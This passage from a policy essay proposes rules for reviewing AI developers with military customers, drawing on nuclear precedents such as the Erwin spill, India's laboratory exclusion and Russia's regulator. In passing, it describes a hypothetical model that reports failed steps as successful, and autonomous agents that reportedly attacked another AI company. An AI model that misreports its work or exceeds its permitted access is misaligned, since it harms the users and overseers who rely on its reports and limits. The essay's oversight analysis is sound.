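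Some work suggests this is feasible. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) proposed that governments exchange the results of safety tests on military AI, including tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave. It argued that these results describe what a model does while revealing relatively little about how its makers built it. A state that had already disclosed a weakness would also be more credible if it blamed an incident on a malfunction, which could stop the incident from escalating. Two of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, whose models the exchange would have covered. The paper acknowledged that tests give only a partial view of a model.

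Allies could go further than paragraph 7 and share full results, but that should be optional, and some governments may be unable to do so. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the unpublished American framework for reviewing new models prevents companies from sharing those models with foreign governments.

The annual figures in paragraph 8 would make some failures hard to hide, although they would not reveal what any model does and a government could falsify them. The first report would show if a safety board lacked a quorum or a division had filled only three of its ten posts. A state that reported no accidents for ten years would face questions about how thoroughly it looked for them. The accident count would also make it harder to conceal an accident the way Kyshtym was concealed, because the government would have to lie every year instead of saying nothing.

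The United States could not make this promise today, because the Pentagon office that oversees responsible AI also deploys AI. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would be the most natural body to name under paragraph 5, since it is already independent by law. Congress would have to give it more staff and the power to suspend a model.

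## Giving reviewers access to a developer that holds military secrets

Under the clauses proposed so far, reviewers would work inside a company that also has classified contracts and staff with security clearances. Civil inspectors have worked around military secrets for decades at two American factories that make reactor fuel for the US Navy, Nuclear Fuel Services in Erwin, Tennessee, and BWX Technologies in Lynchburg, Virginia. Private companies run both factories under NRC licences, so the inspectors check for accident risks in buildings where some of the designs are secret.

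### The spill at Erwin

On 6 March 2006, about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked into a glove box (a sealed cabinet that workers reach into through gloves) at Erwin, then spilled onto the floor. If too much of this solution collects in one place, it can start a chain reaction that gives off a lethal burst of radiation. In a letter to the NRC's chairman, Barton (2007), the senior Republican on the House energy committee, repeated the NRC's findings that enough solution had escaped for a chain reaction in the glove box or in a nearby elevator pit, and that such a reaction would probably have killed at least one worker or made them seriously ill.

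No chain reaction occurred, and World Nuclear News' *Military event revealed after over a year* reported that no workers were hurt. The plant stayed closed for seven months, according to Physics Today's *Secrecy Shrouds Accident at Nuclear Plant* (2007). As an inspector, the NRC did much of what a regulator should do. It investigated and, in February 2007, amended the plant's licence to require safety improvements.

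But it did not tell the public for more than a year. In March 2004 Naval Reactors, the Navy's internal regulator, had complained about documents on the NRC's website, fearing that together they could help someone defeat the security at Erwin. That August the NRC told its staff to mark correspondence with the two companies about naval programmes "official use only", and it removed 1,740 documents from its public archive. Barton wrote that in practice it withheld every document associated with the Erwin plant, including many unrelated to security. According to CBS News, it also withheld papers about the secrecy policy.

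Local emergency and public health officials did not hear about the spill either, as Facing South's *Secrecy poses threat to public safety* (2007) reported. When the NRC amended the licence, it gave the public 20 days to ask for a hearing, but it printed the offer in a document the public could not see, and nobody asked for one. Congress learned of the spill in April 2007 from the NRC's annual report on abnormal events. Gregory Jaczko, one of the five commissioners, publicly named the company in a memorandum.

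Barton and a colleague, Ed Whitfield, accepted that the NRC should protect real security information but asked it to restore everything else. By then NRC staff had drafted a more open policy, and the agency had decided to reissue the licence order so that the public could request a hearing. On 19 July the NRC (2007) released the order and other documents on the spill, and said it was reviewing its disclosure policy.

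Inspectors got the access they needed at Erwin, but the regulator then withheld too much from other people. Naval Reactors, the military customer, had asked for secrecy, and the regulator applied it more widely than its own written rule required. Naval Reactors had a fair point that individually harmless facts can be dangerous when combined. That justifies checking documents together before publishing them, but not hiding a spill from the local fire brigade.

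The phrase "official use only" also matters to drafters because it was not a formal classification like "secret", so officials could apply it without meeting the legal tests for classifying information. An AI developer's civil offices should contain very little formally classified material, because the law confines it to approved systems. But they may contain a great deal of unclassified material that a defence customer would not want published, and a review is most likely to go wrong over that material.

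### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed rules for inspecting a place that holds unrelated secrets. If one member suspects another of cheating, it can request a challenge inspection at short notice. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) points out that the inspected state may not refuse. But the state may manage the inspectors' access, and several of the permitted methods have plausible counterparts at an AI developer.

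| At a chemical site | At an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Staff cover sensitive equipment and remove papers | Staff hide military customers' names, prompts and data |
| Staff log off computers that inspectors do not need | Reviewers use a separate terminal with no link to defence projects |
| Instruments report only whether listed chemicals are present | A test program reports only whether a listed failure occurred |
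| Inspectors pick a number of buildings at random | Reviewers pick training runs and model versions at random from the register |

An ordinary chemical analysis would reveal everything in a sample, including a company's unpatented product, so inspectors can use restricted instruments that identify only the chemicals on their list. Similarly, a program that tests an AI model for deception could run on sensitive material and give reviewers a score without showing them the text.

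A state that blocks part of an inspection must also make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way. If it will not open a room, for example, it might let them sample the drains. AI reviews should impose the same duty on developers, so that a refusal does not end the inquiry. A developer that cannot show reviewers a defence ministry's complaint about a model could reproduce the fault for them on the public version.

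Managed access has had little testing under pressure, because no member of the Convention has requested a challenge inspection since it entered into force in 1997. Governments seem to fear retaliation, or the embarrassment of an inspection that finds nothing. Experience with managed access comes from rehearsals, including some that Britain held at its own military sites before the treaty, and from routine visits to chemical plants that have declared their activities. A 1998 US law also lets the president refuse a challenge inspection that might threaten national security, so the treaty's rule against refusal may be weaker than it looks.

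Covering sensitive items during an inspection works less well for software. A chemical inspector can see that something large is under a sheet and ask about it, but a reviewer reading a training log cannot tell that the developer has deleted a line. Redacted files should keep a visible mark for each gap, and the developer should deposit a cryptographic hash of the complete file before the visit so that a referee can later confirm that nobody replaced the file.

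### Submarine fuel

Nuclear safeguards deal with secret places differently, by monitoring what goes in and comes out. States without nuclear weapons normally place all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. The standard agreement, written in the early 1970s, lets them withdraw material from safeguards for a military use other than weapons, and everyone understood this to mean submarine reactors. The state must first arrange with the agency when safeguards will stop, when they will resume and what it will report in between. The agency has no power to approve the military activity and receives no classified information about it.

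No such arrangement has yet taken effect. The current case is AUKUS, the 2021 partnership under which Britain and the United States will help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines, with the first expected in the early 2030s. Their sealed reactors will contain weapons-grade uranium and need no refuelling during the submarine's life. Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel for the programme, and in 2023 it began negotiating an arrangement with the IAEA. China has argued that all the agency's members should have a say in the arrangement, but Australia treats it as a matter between itself and the agency.

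AUKUS is a useful precedent for handling the boundary between a base model and a defence version. Reviewers could record a model's fingerprint when it moves to a military network, along with the date and the base model it came from, and agree never to ask what happens inside that network. If they later found a fault in the base model, they would know which military versions to warn about.

They could not verify much more than that. An inspector can tell whether any uranium is missing by weighing the fuel on its return, because uranium cannot be copied. But an army that returns or deletes a model may have kept copies. The arrangement for submarine fuel also does not cover whether the reactors are safe to operate. A separate Australian regulator, created by a 2024 law, is responsible for that.

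### Notifying others of an accident

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident reaches further into military activity than any other nuclear treaty, but it requires very little of governments. States adopted it in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl. It covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", so it includes the naval reactors that the Convention on Nuclear Safety leaves out. It also covers fuel plants and waste facilities, with no exemption for military ones.

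When an accident may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for another state's safety, the government must promptly tell the states at risk, directly or through the IAEA, what happened, when and where. It must follow up with what it knows about the cause, the release and the weather. It does not have to admit anyone to the site or describe the reactor's design. This duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons. A state "may" notify others of those, and the five nuclear-armed members of the Security Council said in 1986 that they would.

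The state that had the accident decides whether it has a duty to notify others. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, and a reprocessing plant at Mayak was the most likely source. Russia denied that anything had happened there. Even if it had admitted the release, it might have argued that it owed no notice because the amounts were too small to endanger people in Europe. Other states could detect the ruthenium with their own instruments, but they would have no equivalent way to detect a fault in an AI model on a closed network.

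A comparable duty for AI could apply to any serious fault that may exist in versions used in other countries, whoever found it. The notice would identify the base model, describe the behaviour and suggest a precaution. It could leave out the mission, as the warnings to developers proposed in the previous section would. Governments that would never admit a reviewer to a targeting centre might still accept this duty.

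### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026 developers began giving outsiders much better access than the Convention on Nuclear Safety gives anyone. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, "employee-like access". Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require some redactions.

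The first results came three weeks later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

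Redactions made for a narrow purpose can therefore still remove most of the evidence. In response, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also had the right to say whether its findings depended heavily on anything redacted. Readers still have to take METR's word for much of the reasoning, but they know which parts.

The arrangement left room for disagreement. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) the same day. The evaluators agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. They described every redaction that mattered to their conclusions.

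METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) compared the full text of a report on Claude Opus 4.6 with the public version and asked four questions about the five deleted passages: how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were accurate, whether the redactions balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any of them affected a point on which METR disagreed with the report. METR found the redactions largely reasonable, though it would have added "operational security" to the stated reason for one and thought that part of another could be published. The same questions would suit military redactions equally well, provided that somebody with a clearance could read the deleted text.

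OpenAI's programme is more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) introduced assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They can publish after OpenAI has redacted confidential information, and OpenAI can ask them to delay. In September, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) had reported that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors disclosed them.

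The details vary between the four. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limited its work. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves each staff member, and the team gets six weeks with a handful of models. Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, but an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full report and can hear disputes over access and redactions. That is better than leaving disputes to the manager whose work is under review, though the committee is still part of OpenAI's structure.

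Conversations with employees are the hardest thing to control. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it may not publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and every review agreement should include this rule.

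Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It is right about the standards, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also points out.

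Military secrecy would be a poor reason for restrictions like these. Classified information should not be on a company's ordinary messaging system, and if it is, the developer has a security problem to fix anyway. Engineers who work on both sides of the boundary are a harder case, because they may not remember where they learned something.

Reviewers can also protect secrets by limiting what their own staff see and say. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, gives each unreleased model an animal codename, and shows a model's output only to the researchers on that project. It trains staff with mock questioning and warns them that confirming they do *not* have access to something can reveal information by exclusion. If a reviewer discusses every version except one, the listener can infer which version is secret, so reviewers should give the same answer about all of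 them.

OpenAI's assessors will concentrate on training and internal use, so their reports are unlikely to contain much about versions delivered to the Pentagon. That focus suits a review of the base model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the cause of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, in which autonomous systems attacked another AI company, because the cause arose much earlier in development.

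An assessor may have military ties too. Faculty, the British company with experience of AI for military drones, now belongs to Accenture and leads Accenture's evaluation work at Anthropic. Such ties may make it easier to find staff with clearances, but they give foreign governments a reason to doubt the findings. The inventory should list the reviewers' defence work alongside the developer's.

### When the reviewer comes from a rival state

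When METR evaluates a company, the company shows the evaluators nearly everything and removes secrets from the report afterwards. This would not work with a Chinese reviewer in San Francisco or an American one in Hangzhou, because the reviewer would still know the secrets after they were removed from the report. The host has to decide what to withhold from a rival's reviewer before the visit.

American export rules would in any case restrict what foreign reviewers could see, because they treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. The host would also worry about information that isn't a military secret. Anthropic removed information from METR's assessment because that information could speed up other AI developers, and a rival state's developers may supply that state's army.

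Rivals have inspected each other's most sensitive sites. Under the first START treaty, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles, each side kept inspectors at some of the other's missile plants around the clock. Wasil and colleagues explain that the inspectors could examine any vehicle or container big enough to hold a missile covered by the treaty, and did not need to examine smaller ones. An American agency trained escorts to accompany the inspectors. Under the later New START treaty, hosts could cover warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their shape.

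These inspectors were answering simple questions about number and size. An AI reviewer's questions are more complicated, but some of the same protection would still apply. Reviewers from a rival state could choose the tests and watch the results on a terminal, while specialists from a third country handled the weights and training records. The host could reject individual reviewers, as states can reject individual IAEA inspectors, but only up to a fixed number, so that it could not reject them all. The rival would have to trust the third country, and Washington and Beijing might need more time to agree on one than the review itself would take.

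If a developer publishes its weights, as DeepSeek does, foreign reviewers can do much of this at home without permission. They would still need to visit to examine the training data and the developer's monitoring. A review on paper is also easier to arrange between enemies than a visit, and Pakistan took part in the discussion of India's reactors that way.

Inspections by rivals can be disrupted by events unrelated to safety. Russia stopped American inspections in August 2022 and suspended New START the following February because of Western support for Ukraine. The United States then revoked Russian inspectors' visas. An international body with staff from many states might keep its access longer than two governments inspecting each other.

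### The US–China incident channel

Even if the United States and China won't admit each other's reviewers, they can still warn each other. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. The channel is best understood as a notification arrangement, closer to the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident than to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. It should not count as a safety review.

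Rivals can benefit from reporting accidents to each other. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate one of their nuclear weapons, mainly because they feared that the other side might mistake an accident for an attack. AI agents create a similar danger. If an American developer's agents broke into a Chinese company's network, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, a prompt report from the US government could persuade the Chinese government that no US official had ordered the break-in.

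The channel needs an agreed list of events that require a message and a time limit, measured in hours, for sending it. It also needs to cover military models, because a channel limited to civilian incidents would leave out the ones most likely to cause a crisis. Each side needs a technically competent person who will answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

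Even a good notification channel carries only what the sender chooses to report. A government might stay silent for fear of revealing a weakness the other side could exploit, and that fear would often be reasonable. Notification also comes after something has gone wrong, whereas a review might find the fault beforehand.

### One visit, step by step

Suppose reviewers spend ten working days at the invented developer described earlier, which trained one defence version in its commercial data centre and a classified one elsewhere.

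Before the visit, the developer sends the reviewers its register of model versions, with each one's parent model and fingerprint. It declares how much computing power each training run used and whether any classified data entered the main run. It lists all serious incidents in the past year, including those a defence customer reported, but leaves out the mission. The government adds its notices for the two excepted versions, and the body that oversees them confirms that they exist.

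On days one to three, the reviewers check the declaration against records the developer keeps for other purposes, such as chip usage and electricity bills. The commercial data centre should account for 117 of the developer's 118 units of computing power. If the records show that it used 120, the reviewers ask about the extra three. The most likely explanation is failed experiments, but it could also be an undeclared defence version. If it was failed experiments, the developer can show the logs.

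**On days four to eight**, the reviewers test the base model and the public version, then repeat the tests on copies fine-tuned with unclassified, military-style data. They also read monitoring records and interview employees they choose themselves. Employees with a clearance may decline to answer a question. The reviewers count these refusals but draw no conclusions from any single one.

The reviewers do not see military prompts, classified data, the layout of military networks or the names of cleared staff. They do not test the defence versions, which are the national overseer's responsibility. When the developer withholds a document that is otherwise in scope, it marks the gap, gives a reason, and offers other evidence on the same point.

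The reviewers draft their report on the last two days. They have found that the model sometimes reports failed steps to its user as successful. The developer's incident list contains the same fault, reported by a defence customer planning supply flights. The draft mentions both the reviewers' finding and the customer's report, and the defence ministry wants the whole finding removed.

Neither the ministry nor the developer should decide, since one bought the model and the other sold it. The reviewers should not decide alone either, because they cannot judge what an enemy might do with the information. A further paragraph could follow the eight already proposed:

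> (9) Reviewers may always publish the fact that they withheld information, who asked them to, the reason given, and the effect on their conclusions. Before the visit, the government and the reviewing body must jointly appoint a referee with the necessary clearance, who must settle any dispute within 14 days. Nobody may withhold a safety finding merely because it is embarrassing or concerns a defence customer. The referee may delay publication of an unfixed fault for up to 90 days, and must inform the body overseeing any affected version at once.

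In this case, the referee would probably remove references to the supply flights and the customer but keep the description of the fault. Publication might wait until the ministry had replaced its copy. The hospitals that use the public version should get a private warning on the same day as the army, because the fault endangers them too and the delay is meant only to keep it from attackers. A referee from the host country will not convince every foreign government, but few states would show their secrets to anyone else.

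Some signs during a visit suggest that secrecy is covering up a safety problem:

- The developer withholds everything connected with a customer or a building, whatever it contains, as the NRC did with Erwin.
- Nobody will show the reviewers the rule under which a document is secret.
- A version becomes military soon after it does badly in a test.
- A document that the developer used to publish becomes confidential after an accident.
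- The developer refuses a record and will not offer any other evidence on the same point.
- Engineers describe a fault that is missing from the incident list.

All of these can have innocent explanations. A new contract may have made a version military in the same week as a bad test. The reviewers should ask the national overseer, who can read the secret material, for a yes or no answer on whether it contains an unreported safety problem. If the overseer will not answer either, the reviewers should publish that refusal.

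## Keeping the exclusion from growing

Once military work is exempt from review, a developer can save time and avoid awkward findings by calling more of its work military. Its government, which grants the exemption under the clause proposed earlier, may agree because it wants the work done quickly. The developer cannot sell an exempt version to the public, so the label helps most with models that it uses only internally or plans to release later.

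Nuclear exclusions have sometimes grown in this way, though rarely for this reason alone.

### India's weapons laboratory

India's civil regulator, the AERB, reviewed facilities at the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre from 1983 to 2000, according to the AERB's own history. But the journalist Ramachandran reported that the centre kept the board's inspectors out of the division that shaped plutonium into weapon cores, sometimes using maintenance as an excuse, and out of parts of its enrichment and reprocessing plants. When the board's chairman asked to apply safety procedures to the nuclear submarine project, he was apparently told to consider the project nonexistent.

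These exclusions were informal and covered particular rooms or projects. On 25 April 2000, two years after India's nuclear tests, the head of the Department of Atomic Energy signed a memorandum that handed safety regulation of the whole centre to an internal committee. Most of the centre's research was civilian. The memorandum also covered the centre's outlying units, including a cosmic-ray laboratory at Gulmarg and a sewage treatment plant in Vadodara.

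The government told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, that the change would ensure safety in "strategic activities" and followed the practice of other nuclear-weapon states (*Bhabha Atomic Research Centre*, 2000). The centre would still follow the principles in the board's safety codes and keep public radiation exposure within the board's limits. The board's new chairman said the memorandum removed the earlier "fuzziness". This is a fair point, since inspectors who can enter only the harmless rooms may give false reassurance.

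Gopalakrishnan, the chairman who had asked about the submarine, objected in *Undermining Nuclear Safety* (2000) that the people who managed the installations would now regulate them. Ramachandran added that the department would not name the committee's members, and suggested giving the job to a special group bound by the secrecy law.

A sewage plant with no weapons secrets lost its outside regulator because the memorandum defined the exclusion by organisation. The hub rule in India's later separation plan has a similar weakness. The procedure was also poor, because the memorandum was confidential and one member of the Atomic Energy Commission told Ramachandran he had not known that it covered all the centre's facilities. A bill described in the Press Information Bureau's *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India* (2025) gives the board statutory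 recognition, which protects its existence but not necessarily its jurisdiction.

### Russia's civil regulator

On 31 December 1991 President Boris Yeltsin made Russia's civil regulator, Gosatomnadzor, responsible for nuclear safety in military as well as peaceful work. Filonov (1996) wrote in *Defense Ministry Oversees Itself* that the Defence Ministry did not comply. In July 1995 Yeltsin gave in and let the ministry supervise its own nuclear facilities.

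General Yevgeniy Maslin, who ran the ministry's nuclear weapons directorate, argued that the civil inspectors lacked experience and that American nuclear weapons had no outside overseer either. Filonov, who had commanded a nuclear-technical unit, answered that the regulator had staffed its weapons branch with officers from Maslin's directorate, and that the general in charge of the branch had served 37 years in the directorate and its units. Filonov's argument seems stronger. The head of Gosatomnadzor worried most about how the military stored and transported submarine fuel, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia's Nuclear Watchdog Worried* (1995). The Independent reported a former colonel's allegation that the military wrote off lost radioactive equipment without looking for it.

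The wording of the exclusion then caused trouble at the shipyards. A 1995 law excluded "nuclear power installations of military application", which other federal laws were supposed to regulate. Kudrik (1997) found that no such laws existed. The Justice Ministry had also refused to let the Defence Ministry's inspectorate issue licences, because the inspectorate lacked the competence, so nobody could license a military reactor. Civil inspectors had been working at yards that dismantled retired submarines, but they had to suspend their inspections when new licensing rules repeated the phrase, because a submarine's reactor was clearly military even after the submarine was retired.

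Russia's exclusion came mainly from a powerful ministry refusing outsiders. Nobody relabelled civil work, but the exclusion still reached the dismantling of old reactors, which had little to do with fighting. The exclusion has also lasted. NTI's *Federal Service for Environmental, Technological and Nuclear Oversight (Rostekhnadzor)* notes that Gosatomnadzor's successor is not responsible for the safety of military facilities. Neither Russia nor India set a date for its exclusion to lapse.

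### Where the exclusion stayed small

Other exclusions stayed the same size or shrank. India left all its power reactors with the civil regulator, including the eight it keeps out of safeguards, and the NRC still licenses Watts Bar. The US Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988, and Britain brought its warhead factories under civil licensing in 1997.

Electricity companies had little reason to seek military status, because civil status gave them customers and often foreign fuel. India opened more reactors to safeguards in return for nuclear trade. Governments could give AI developers the same incentive by letting hospitals, banks and civilian agencies buy only models that reviewers had examined.

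### The American reactor orders of May 2025

The most recent case is more about speed than secrecy. American law already allowed the Energy and Defense Departments to run their own reactors without an NRC licence. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed executive orders that use those powers for private companies' reactors as well.

One of them, Executive Order 14299 (*Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security*, Federal Register, 2025), requires a reactor "regulated by the United States Army" to be operating at a domestic base by 30 September 2028. It also tells the energy secretary to use all available legal authority to approve privately funded reactors at Energy Department sites, for purposes that include powering AI.

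The government's main reason is resilience, because bases and national laboratories depend on power that an attack or a grid failure could cut off. The other reason is speed. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on a companion order about reactor testing says overregulation has stifled advanced reactors, and promises innovators clear routes by "maximizing DOE's jurisdiction".

Companies have moved quickly. The Energy Department chose 11 projects for a pilot programme in August 2025, and four reactors had achieved a chain reaction by early July 2026 (Department of Energy, 2026). A fifth company, Oklo, started a test reactor in Texas in August 2026, less than a year after breaking ground. The department cleared the reactor for unrestricted operation that November (World Nuclear News, *US test reactor cleared for operations*, 2026). Starting a reactor is a modest test, however, and the fourth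 reactor, Aalo-X, was started at zero power.

In August 2026, the U.S. Army chose five companies to own and operate micro-reactors at five bases, with up to $2.2 billion in government money. In the Army's *Army reaches agreement with private industry for nuclear micro-reactors* (2026), an official said the programme would be a complete success only when companies had reactors they could sell to "other buyers beyond just the military".

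The NRC has prepared for that with a rule, completed in October 2026, that lets a company applying for a commercial licence rely on an earlier approval by the Energy or Defense Department. The applicant must show how that approval satisfies the NRC's requirements and address any change in design, site, hazards or safety assumptions, according to the agency's *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*. But another of the May orders calls for the NRC to consider only risks that arise from the new use, and not to revisit those the other departments have dealt with.

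In Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026), the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the rule was "not a shortcut". Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, replied that the NRC must keep making its own judgements because its procedures are "far more rigorous and transparent" than those of the other two departments. If Lyman is right about the procedures, a weakness in the earlier approval could pass into the civil licence without anyone reviewing it again.

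None of this automatically removes a reactor from international review. The United States once counted an Energy Department reactor as covered by the Convention on Nuclear Safety, and it could report on these reactors too. A reactor that powers an Army base is the hardest to call "civil", even if a private company owns it.

### AI data centres as defence facilities

Executive Order 14299 also directs the energy secretary to "initiate the process for designating" AI data centres as critical defence facilities, "where appropriate". The instruction covers centres at Energy Department sites or operating in coordination with them. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the order describes this less precisely, as an instruction simply to designate them.

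The term comes from a law on the security of the electricity supply. Designating a data centre would affect how the government protects its power, but would not exempt the models inside from any safety review. The danger is that a later scope clause could exclude "defence facilities" and so exempt any models that companies train there.

Several data centres are on the way:

- **Savannah River.** In July 2026 the agency that maintains American nuclear warheads chose the contractor Amentum for lease talks on a 1-gigawatt data centre at this weapons site, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). It would run on gas at first and nuclear power later.
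- **Paducah.** The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes a private investment of more than $100 billion at a former uranium enrichment site in Kentucky, with completion expected in 2031.
- **Portsmouth.** SoftBank is a partner in a data centre and power complex at another former enrichment site, in Ohio.
- **Oak Ridge.** Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, reported in August 2026 that the department was not taking up the proposals it had requested for this site in Tennessee.

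It is unclear whether the department has designated any of them. Neither the Paducah announcement nor the Department of Energy's general page on data centres, *Powering America's AI Future*, mentions a designation, but the department might not announce one. The idea also has supporters in Congress. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) defined "defense support infrastructure activity" to include building data centres.

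### Three routes out of review

A developer could try to keep a model out of review by relabelling its training run. It could begin training its next public model, find a defence customer halfway through, and declare the result a defence version. Because the proposed clause keeps every base model in review, the developer would have to describe the run as an adaptation of an older model. Outsiders could look for a label that changed after the run started and an implausibly large adaptation.

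Developers should have to label a training run before it begins, and any adaptation that uses more than a tenth of its base model's compute should be treated as a new base model. The invented developer's defence versions used 1 and 2 per cent. The one-tenth threshold is a judgement. A developer could stay below it by splitting one large run into several, so reviewers should add up all the training since the last model they examined.

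A developer could train its next base model at a government site, in a data centre like the one planned for Savannah River, and argue that reviewers cannot enter a weapons complex. Reviewers might notice that the developer's declared compute was falling while it kept buying chips and hiring engineers.

Declared totals help keep the exclusion from growing, provided they include every chip a developer owns or rents, wherever it is. Reviewers don't need to enter an excluded site if the developer brings out the logs and a copy of the model, much as India offered to move the fuel from the Apsara reactor. This fails if the government owns the chips and employs the engineers, because the developer then has nothing to declare. Only a duty on the government itself would cover that case, and governments are least likely to accept such a duty.

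**Adopting a military version for general use.** A military version exempt from safety review could spread from a defence ministry to the police, then to the courts and eventually to the public. A developer could also use that version to write training text for its next public model, which could pass on its behaviour without its weights. Purchase notices from civilian agencies would reveal the first route. The second would be harder to detect, and the only evidence might be a public model whose training data the developer cannot fully account for.

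A version should therefore enter review before its first civil use. The Joint Convention's transfer rule would be too weak a model, because it applies only after material has moved permanently into an exclusively civilian programme. The NRC's new rule is a better model, but reviewers should be able to see how a defence ministry carried out its tests before accepting them.

Three more paragraphs could follow the nine already proposed:

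> (10) Each year a developer must declare all the computing power it used, wherever the chips were, with separate figures for training and running models and for civil and excepted work. A government must do the same for frontier models it trains itself. The declaration must explain any fall in the civil share of more than five percentage points in a year, or ten since the first declaration. (11) A developer must label each training run as civil or excepted before the run begins. A minister who does not manage the work must sign each exception, and the reviewing body must publish the minister's name. An exception lapses after two years unless the minister signs again. (12) Nobody may use an excepted version, or a model trained on its output, for a purpose outside the annex until reviewers have examined it. Reviewers may rely on earlier tests only if they can read the full records.

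The signature in paragraph 11 is a response to the Indian memorandum, which the head of the department that owned the centre signed in confidence. A determined government could still renew an exclusion after the two-year limit, but somebody would have to decide to do so, and they might not renew it for a sewage plant.

Security services will object to paragraph 10, since anyone who knows a developer's total and its civil share can calculate the size of its defence work. The reviewing body could accept rounded figures and keep them confidential. This would reduce the risk but not remove it, because some of the body's staff may come from rival states.

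### A fall from 95 to 70 per cent

Suppose a developer declares that civil work took 95 per cent of its compute last year and 70 per cent this year. If it used 100 units last year, 95 were civil and 5 excepted. Very different second years fit the new percentage:

| What happened this year | Total | Civil | Excepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total stayed the same | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Civil work stayed the same | 135.7 | 95 | 40.7 |
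| Total doubled | 200 | 140 | 60 |
| Excepted work stayed the same | 16.7 | 11.7 | 5 |

In every row, the amount of excepted work for each unit of civil work has risen by the same factor:

(30 / 70) ÷ (5 / 95) ≈ 8.1

If the declaration is accurate, a reviewer can conclude that excepted work has grown about eightfold relative to civil work. The percentages alone do not show that any work was moved out of review. In the second row, the developer did as much civil work as before and bought new chips for a defence customer, and in the last row its civil business collapsed.

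The totals narrow down the possible explanations. If they match the first row, 25 units have gone from the civil side to the excepted side. Relabelling or a move to a government site would cause this, but it would also happen if the developer had cancelled a public model and taken on a defence contract instead.

The reviewer should next ask how much of the excepted compute was used for training, since an army at war might use a model far more heavily without anyone training a new one. If most of the 30 units were used for training, they are hard to explain as adaptation, and the reviewer should ask whether the excepted work includes a base model. The reviewer can also check the number of excepted versions in the government's annual report. If there were two last year and there are still two, at least one has probably become much larger.

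The reviewer could not conclude that the developer was evading review or that its models had become less safe. The reviewer also could not be sure that the figures were true, because nobody could check them on a classified site. Even a steady 95 per cent would not prove good behaviour, because small runs matter too.

A developer that wanted to avoid questions could also move its work into the exclusion slowly. If it moved four percentage points a year, it would never exceed the yearly limit in paragraph 10, but its civil share would fall from 95 to 75 per cent in five years. The second limit is measured from the first declaration, so the developer would have to explain the change in the third year.
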